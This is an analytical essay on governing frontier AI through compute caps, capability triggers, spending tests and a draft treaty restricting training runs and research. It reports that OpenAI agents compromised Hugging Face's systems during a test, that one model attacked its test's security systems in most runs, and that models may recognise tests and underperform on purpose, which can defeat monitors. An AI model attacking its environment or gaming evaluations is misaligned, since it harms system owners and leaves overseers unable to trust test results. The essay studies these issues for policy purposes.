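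The lowest limit that inspectors can enforce against large-scale cheating may already be higher than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If inspectors can't find clusters of that size, the draft treaty's cap will be close to the lowest they can enforce on the day it takes effect.

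A commenter on MIRI's post took this argument further, suggesting that someone might be able to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, roughly a day of computing on one H100. Governments could hardly enforce a limit that low, so the commenter thought a plan should not depend on enforcing one. If that guess is right, lowering the cap only delays the problem.

### Errors in both directions

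A cap that falls too slowly lets someone train a dangerous model legally. The mistake may be permanent, since the developer can copy the model or publish its weights before anyone tests it properly. Heim and Koessler suggest setting a threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, to allow for future improvements in post-training. According to an estimate Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models would have used up a tenfold margin on science and mathematics tests.

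A cap that falls too fast forbids harmless work. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, repeating GPT-3's training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP with the original method would become illegal after about 13 months, although nobody considers GPT-3 dangerous today. AlphaFold, the protein model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. If the cap instead fell 60-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over two years, and AlphaFold's developers would then need an exemption.

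These examples also show that a falling cap treats developers unequally. Its rate is based on efficient methods, so a university that uses older ones loses capability each time the cap falls, while a developer with a secret technique may lose nothing. No single rate can suit developers whose efficiency differs as widely as Mertens and colleagues found.

MIRI accepts that a low cap would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but thinks one set too high would be very dangerous. If a cap is meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, it makes sense to err on the side of lowering it quickly, because governments can raise it later but cannot undo a training run. This argument is weaker for a trigger, because a regulator who misses a model can still order tests once its capabilities become known, unless the developer has already released the weights.

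Governments may also find it hard to reverse a cut. Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could block an increase, perhaps because it expected the other to benefit more. Either could also block a permanent reduction, and the cap would then stay at 10^24 FLOP while the models trained below it improved. With a schedule, the cap would instead keep falling unless both governments agreed to stop it.

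## Can the trigger be a measured capability instead?

A compute limit has to fall over time because it measures what goes into a model. A capability trigger is a threshold on what the model can do in tests, so it measures an effect, as yield does. If developers learn to reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, the model still crosses the trigger, and regulators don't have to revise the threshold. But they do have to test reliably what a model can do, which is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

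In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10^26 threshold. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. So far, AI companies have used capability triggers more than governments have.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that company policies of this kind rest on conditional promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability. Anthropic wrote its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

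OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity level called Critical, above one called High. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

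On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted without waiting for a firm answer. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted on its own.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and during the test it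 found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

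Measuring training compute might have identified Astra as a large model, but it couldn't have shown that Astra could break out of a browser. Reaching the trigger also brought new safeguards, which OpenAI warned might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Even so, the Critical threshold is much less exact than 150 kilotons. It specifies no score or number of systems, so someone has to decide how many count as "many" and how well protected they must be. The evidence OpenAI described came mainly from browser software and one operating system, and a stricter assessor might have asked for more. OpenAI both wrote the definition and decided whether its own product met it.

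### Thresholds that companies can reword

Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes how Anthropic reworded it in 2026. The earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

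Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on ConductAtlas's account the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could give a competent team a lot of help without replacing the world's best specialists. ConductAtlas rates its confidence in the entry as only medium. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for AI research in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the language was unclear. Anthropic says that change did not significantly alter the policy either.

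Neither change is necessarily suspicious, because a threshold for a capability that no model has yet shown will probably need refining. But a capability trigger can also lose its original meaning, because a company can weaken it by changing the definition, even though better training methods don't erode it.

### Using compute to decide when to test

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used effective compute to help decide when to run new tests. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the policy, Anthropic would regularly check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last full assessment, and would carry out another if either had happened.

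How soon the fourfold condition applies depends on how fast training compute and efficiency grow. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a fourfold increase takes about 6.7 months. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, it takes 4.5 months. If training compute stays the same and efficiency grows threefold a year, it takes 15 months, so the six-month rule would apply first.

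Effective compute is hard to measure, but an error matters less in a trigger for testing than in a legal limit. A company that underestimates its efficiency gains tests somewhat late, and the six-month rule limits the delay. The post criticized the promise to check "routinely" as too vague and argued that Anthropic should simply commit to a full assessment at least every six months.

### The EU's power to designate models

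Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues note that the model must then have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

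- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

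Only some of these criteria describe what the model can do. The number of users affects how far any harm could spread, and the number of parameters is as indirect a measure of capability as compute. The Act has no formula for combining them, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify. But the Commission could use this power to cover a model that a compute threshold alone would miss, such as a distilled model that performs as well as its much larger teacher.

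The Act also lets a developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She wants the US Congress to go further and have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. She cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was meant to cover only a few.

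### A trigger based on a combined score

The trigger could also be a threshold on a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated index based on the same approach, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the original scale, so a trigger at 2.65 would cover any later model that performs as well as GPT-5, however its developer trained it.

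Such a trigger would adjust automatically for algorithmic progress. Rearranging the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted gives the compute at which a model reaches a chosen score *S*:

compute = e^((S − b) / k)

Here *k* is again the effect of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the method. As *b* rises, the compute needed falls, according to their estimates, by a factor of about 5.9 a year. Regulators would not have to predict that rate or agree on a schedule.

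However, the score measures general ability, while regulators are usually concerned about more specific abilities. A model could reach 2.65 mainly through mathematics and programming while knowing little about pathogens. A specialised biological model might be dangerous yet fail most of the benchmarks. Models also don't suddenly become dangerous at 2.65, so that threshold would be as arbitrary as 10^25.

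### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Over two years, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters overtook more and more of the larger ones on a public leaderboard for open models. Hooker attributes this to better data and to techniques applied after the main training run, which add little to total compute.

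She also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but they predict performance on particular tasks much less reliably. Programming ability has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically.

Hooker uses the biological threshold in the revoked US order as an example. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the limit of 10^23 operations sixfold but did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. Yet a developer could avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b had biological abilities but probably did not count as biological models for that reason. A single general threshold has the opposite problem with multilingual models, which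 need extra compute for each language they cover and so reach the limit sooner. Hooker had some professional interest in that point because she had helped develop Aya 23, a multilingual model.

Hooker's comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. They use parameter counts rather than training compute, and often compare a new small model with an older large one. They show how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated, but not that compute is uninformative at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that greater training compute explained 80–90% of performance among the best models. Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger, because lawmakers can't choose a compute level that corresponds to a dangerous ability without knowing where that ability will appear.

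Hooker proposes that regulators rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that concern them, and examine the top 5–10% each year. She compares this relative cutoff to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises as wages grow.

The percentage would give regulators a fairly predictable workload, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. If every model released in a year were harmless, regulators would still examine the top 5%, and if half were dangerous, they would miss most of the dangerous ones. A poverty line can reasonably depend on what other people earn, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when better models are released. Regulators could instead set a fixed level on the index.

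### Separate jobs for compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using three measures for different purposes.

| Threshold | What it measures | Recommended use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | operations used in training | choosing which models to examine | only loosely related to risk |
| Capability | what the model can do | deciding when more safeguards are necessary | hard to test, and ignores who uses the model |
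| Risk | likelihood and severity of harm | helping to set the capability thresholds | estimates are unreliable |

A risk threshold directly sets how much danger is acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

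Nobody can yet estimate the risks of an AI model with comparable confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that governments or companies first decide how much risk they will accept, for example of a biological attack. They would then trace how a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. That level would become the capability threshold, and tests would determine whether a model had reached it.

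The same capability can carry different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Likewise, an explosion with a 150-kiloton yield does far more harm in a city than in an underground test shaft. Koessler and colleagues think companies tend to consider whether a capability could cause harm without considering how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict. But they warn that a risk threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

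### Capability is known only after training

Developers cannot reliably measure a capability before the model exists, and abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale. Some researchers think such jumps come largely from scoring answers only as right or wrong, but a regulator may still care mainly about whether the model gets the right answer.

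The delay is a serious problem if training or testing is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident, which did not involve Astra, and early results from Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. A trigger that applied only before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

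One reply is to test models during training. MIRI's draft treaty would let inspectors do this for large runs, and a developer can save copies of a model at intervals and test each one. But a low capability score halfway through does not show that the finished model will be safe. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that capabilities may even be indeterminate until training ends.

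The trigger therefore needs a safety margin. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required models to be well short of a dangerous capability, not merely below it. Using the scale from Ho and colleagues, it is possible to estimate how large a margin should be. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model's score can rise between tests by:

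0.168 × ln(4) ≈ 0.23

If later post-training might improve a model as much as another tenfold increase in compute would, the margin grows to 0.168 × ln(40), or about 0.62. That is more than half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a cautious trigger would also cover many models considerably less capable than the ones it is meant to catch.

OpenAI applied a different kind of margin to Astra by acting once it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This avoids waiting for proof, but the company had to have a powerful model before it had reason to doubt. A capability trigger can stop further training or a release, but it cannot prevent the first dangerous model from being built, which a compute cap might do.

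### The result depends on the test

GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. This benchmark presents unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

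A legal trigger at 80% would have covered Astra when tested with one set of software but not the other. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, since the standard software is the same for all of them. But the higher score may be more relevant for a trigger meant to catch dangerous models, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever software makes it work best.

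Safeguards raise the same question. OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra came from a version with special access for defensive work, not the one ordinary users get. In another OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who tested only the public version might conclude that Astra had become less dangerous, even though its underlying ability had grown. The distinction matters most if someone steals the model or finds a way around its refusals.

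Testers may also fail to get the best performance from a model, which is known as under-elicitation. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's staff acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's earlier tests, but thought the risk was low because the models were still far from the thresholds. That defence weakens as models approach the thresholds. Testing also cannot fully prove that a model lacks an ability. Pistillo and colleagues add that there is no standard method, so two competent testers may reach different conclusions about the same model.

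A model's capability, unlike the yield of an explosion, keeps changing after release as users find better prompts and tools, so the law would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

### Tests that become too easy

A test can no longer distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so OpenAI needed new tests to find out how much harder a task Astra could manage.

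METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has a similar problem with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. A regulator could not use these tasks to enforce a trigger at, for example, 40 hours until METR had written longer ones and paid people to attempt them.

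A law that names a particular benchmark could therefore become outdated as quickly as one that names a FLOP threshold. A safer law would define the dangerous ability in general terms and let an expert body replace the tests. OpenAI's framework works roughly this way, since its definition of Critical stayed the same when ExploitBench became too easy. Combined scores also help, because they can link new benchmarks to old ones through models tested on both.

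### Models that recognise tests, and developers who avoid them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better behaved. It may well be, but a model that recognised the test would also have scored zero. OpenAI says the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal use.

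Developers may have their own reasons to want a low score, and could train a model to produce one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if developers come under regulation when they find a dangerous capability, they have an incentive not to look for one. That would be especially harmful because much of what the public currently knows about such dangers comes from developers.

Monitoring can help with the first problem. OpenAI uses automated systems to read Astra's written reasoning as it works, which may show that the model is treating a task as a possible test. But written reasoning may omit some of what affects a model's behaviour. Outside testers can reduce the developer's influence if they have enough access and use tests the developer has not seen. Neither measure helps if the developer isn't required to test the model.

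### Compute first, tests second

A compute threshold can trigger the requirement to test a model, because it applies whether or not the developer suspects a danger. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as an initial filter in this way. The regulator could also require some precautions from the start, such as better protection against theft, and remove them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

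Errors matter less in a filter than in a cap, so regulators can set a filter lower, but a lower filter means more models to test, which limits how low they can go. Pistillo and colleagues found that only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time they wrote.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article in Transformer, defends this use of compute. It accepts that reasoning models make training compute a less complete guide to capability, but treats this as a problem governments can solve. It also argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about the compute. That argument is convincing for the most expensive models, but much less so for a distilled model that cost a few million dollars.

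Small models remain the main gap, because a model below the threshold may never undergo the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability. The Commission can designate such models, which partly fills the gap, but only if someone notices the capability, and by then the developer may already have published the weights.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems and avoiding model thresholds almost entirely. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Ball joined the White House science office after making this proposal.

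They think regulating AI companies is more like regulating banks than approving drugs. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank changes how it operates. An AI company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or run hundreds of small models together to do something that none could do alone. Rules for individual models above a compute threshold could miss both dangers.

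A spending test also avoids some difficult questions about counting compute. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy, regulators have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a large model produces a better design for a small one, they have to decide whether some of the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could follow changes in companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

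California and New York already use a simple version of this approach in their $500 million revenue tests. According to Maldonado, an Illinois law and a draft federal bill do the same. All of these rules also keep a compute threshold.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also prefers thresholds based on revenue to ones based on training cost, in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It points out that several companies may now train a model in turn, so no single one bears the whole cost. The firm invests in start-ups, which a revenue threshold would mostly exempt. Such a threshold could also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model before it has a product or any revenue.

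A limit in dollars also loses its meaning as technology improves, and faster than a limit in FLOP does. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute within that budget grows about 4.2-fold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that a spending test would need fewer changes to keep covering the leading companies, because those companies' budgets are also growing. But it would not keep covering everyone who can build a model with a given dangerous capability.

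The Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It argues that a threshold should be measurable and should correlate with the risk that the law addresses. A company's size is easy to check but is weak evidence about any particular model. A large company may build mostly harmless systems. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a company could rent the chips for ten final training runs of 10^26 FLOP for about $700 million and still have $300 million for other research before reaching the $1 billion line.

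## Can a cap on single training runs keep up?

A cap on training runs prevents developers from reaching a dangerous capability only while that capability takes a run larger than the cap. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that for a cap to work, advanced models must need large clusters of chips that governments monitor, and models small enough to train below the cap must stay harmless. Barnett helped write MIRI's draft treaty and wants governments to keep the option of a cap, which gives him a reason to stress how easily they could lose it.

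### How the two conditions fail

Better training methods weaken both conditions because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Developers can then train one within the cap, and later on a cluster too small to attract attention.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult but possible to reverse, because governments could in principle find and collect the chips. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so each year of progress before a cap begins permanently weakens the cap. By contrast, the two governments could wait from 1974 to 1976 to apply the yield limit without changing what 150 kilotons meant.

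Developers can also defeat the first condition without becoming more efficient. In distributed training, many small clusters in different places train one model together over the internet. Each cluster might be small enough to escape monitoring, even though the whole run exceeds the cap. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett expects that a capable evader might get around the traffic checks.

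### Why cap training at all?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the ideal rule would ban dangerous AI development directly. It calls this "currently intractable", because people don't understand the dangers well enough, and uses large training runs as a proxy.

Barnett adds that restricting training is much easier than restricting use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would have no known way to prove to another government that no copy remained. A cap that holds avoids this problem because the model is never trained.

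### What the draft treaty adds to its cap

The treaty's drafters do not expect the 10^24 FLOP cap to hold by itself, so they add limits on research, a list of permitted techniques and controls on chips. Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict distributed training methods and the design of more efficient AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into research it monitors and research it bans. Countries could not fund, teach, host or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. If the restrictions worked, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more slowly, which would protect both of Barnett's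 conditions.

Inspectors would check every run above 10^22 FLOP against the list of permitted techniques. The list covers model designs, optimizers, ways of selecting or generating data, and anything else that changes a model's parameters. It does not restrict prompting, so people could still find better ways to use a finished model.

Such a list cannot stop anyone from inventing a better method in secret, but it makes the invention less useful. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that people with a small hidden cluster would want to try their new method on a large one, where a code review could expose them because nearly all large clusters would be monitored. MIRI also argues that training compute tracks capability more closely when governments restrict progress in algorithms. The list could therefore restore some of the meaning that a FLOP limit otherwise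 loses.

The chip controls leave less unmonitored hardware on which to use new methods, though they don't slow progress in the methods themselves. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site, or declare the site where it stands. It would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow ones could keep serving existing models but could not easily train new models.

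### Would a compute cap have blocked past inventions?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a tight enough cap might slow algorithmic progress without a ban on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against 36 past pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He read the paper that introduced each one and, where it gave enough detail, added up the compute used to train all its models, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

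The table gives six of his examples, with the hardware converted into H100s.

| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | model architecture | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| AdamW | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.15 |
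| FlashAttention | speeds up a central step in transformers | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | spreads training over many chips | negligible | 51 |

A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some of them, such as ZeRO, still needed many chips at once, which is why he measured both quantities.

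Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, around 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on AI chips will do much to slow it in rival countries.

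These hypothetical caps are far stricter than the one in the draft treaty. They limit everything a research group may use, while the treaty limits each training run and lets people keep 16 H100s unmonitored. At the chip speed the drafters assume, 16 H100s could repeat all the arithmetic in the original transformer experiments in about 42 minutes.

The study has gaps that could change the result in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the real work took more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers under a cap would be more careful with compute, and could have made some of the inventions with less. Barnett also counted only the first paper on each idea, although developers often need much larger tests to find out whether an idea works at scale. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. The study also leaves out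 post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A cap might have more effect in future. The compute used for innovations, where it was measurable, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett suspects that compute use grew partly because researchers had more hardware available, so they may not need all of it. A limit on single runs might not stop them anyway, since they could split 10^24 FLOP into a hundred runs of 10^22. The treaty therefore depends heavily on the research limits and the permitted list.

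### Can governments verify limits on research?

Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. He describes 28 ways to check that people obey research limits. For secret projects, he relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects, and a treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for their families. For known companies, he prefers software that reads their code and reports only possible violations, so inspectors don't see trade secrets.

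Some precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so. The United States gives polygraph tests to intelligence staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

Improvements in data may be especially hard to control. An inspector can recognise an unfamiliar optimizer in the code, but may not notice that a developer has chosen better text. The treaty could limit the amount of AI-generated text or the subjects the data covers, but Scher expects such rules to be hard to write. If better data accounts for as much progress as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, this leaves a serious gap in both the research limits and the permitted list.

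Supporters reply that few people can do this research. Scher estimates the total in the tens of thousands, and a large group of well-known specialists would be difficult to hide. Most researchers also want a legal job. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that guess. If the yearly rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to effort, then cutting effort to 10% of its earlier level would shrink a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to 3^0.1, or about 1.12-fold. A hundredfold fall would then take about 42 years instead of four. But the first tenth of the effort may produce much more than a tenth of the progress, especially if the most determined researchers are the ones who continue.

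### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the limits narrow, but they probably could not. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on machine translation, which looks like the kind of specific application the treaty would not restrict, so a reviewer in 2017 could easily have approved the most important advance in the record.

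The drafters cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because much of it is already public and companies use the same methods in ordinary products.

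Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. Some of his proposed measures are mild, such as a protected channel for whistleblowers. Others would require researchers to have monitoring software on their computers or to work in secure rooms without personal devices. In general, measures that give other governments more assurance also restrict scientists more.

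### If AI systems do the research

A ban that relies on watching a few thousand specialists would be much less effective if AI systems could do their work. Anyone with a capable model and enough chips could run many copies of it, and a copied program is harder to find than a person. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

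Inspectors have one advantage, in his view, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Governments could scan what models write for signs of banned research, or allow chips to run only approved models. They could also stop developers from training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research ability. But no test can establish the most a model can do, and inspectors can monitor only the chips whose location they know.

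Scher and colleagues thought it acceptable for people to keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement predates GPT-6 Astra and would need rechecking before anyone signed an agreement.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest limiting which models companies may use for AI research. Their best guess is a rule allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could check when a model finished training far more easily than they could check what it can do. The rule would slow the process in which each model helps build the next, but the permitted models would still improve every month.

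### Does scarcity encourage efficiency?

Barnett thinks a strict cap could plausibly shift effort toward methods that take little compute to develop and work best in small training runs, which are the methods that weaken a cap the most.

The treaty's defenders can answer that a company gains nothing from a technique it may not use, and that investors would stop paying for the work. That answer depends on the research ban, because a government that capped training runs but left research free would give its best engineers a strong incentive to make the cap obsolete. But a cap would also hold back techniques that help mainly in big runs. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, because leading developers have never worked under such a cap.

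### Detection and the direction of the limit

The yield limit stayed at 150 kilotons while seismologists got better at measuring nuclear explosions, so each improvement made the limit easier to enforce. The network that monitors the test ban can now identify explosions about one three-hundredth as large.

The AI training runs that inspectors need to find keep getting smaller. MIRI observes that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips. The table shows how many H100s someone would need to reach, in a 100-day run, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It uses the treaty drafters' assumption about chip speed.

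| Years from now | Compute needed falls 3× a year | Compute needed falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,700 chips | 11,700 chips |
| 1 | 3,900 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 120 |
| 3 | 430 | 12 |
| 4 | 140 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | less than 1 |

If the cluster shrinks by a factor of three each year, it will go from 10,000 chips, which governments could probably find, to 100, which would be hard to find, in a little over four years. If it shrinks by a factor of ten each year, that will take about two years. Limits on research would lengthen both periods if they worked.

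Chips could also become easier to detect. *The Closing Window* recommends that new AI chips carry a tamper-resistant device that reports their location and disables them if it can't. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared. Such devices also wouldn't help with chips that people had already hidden.

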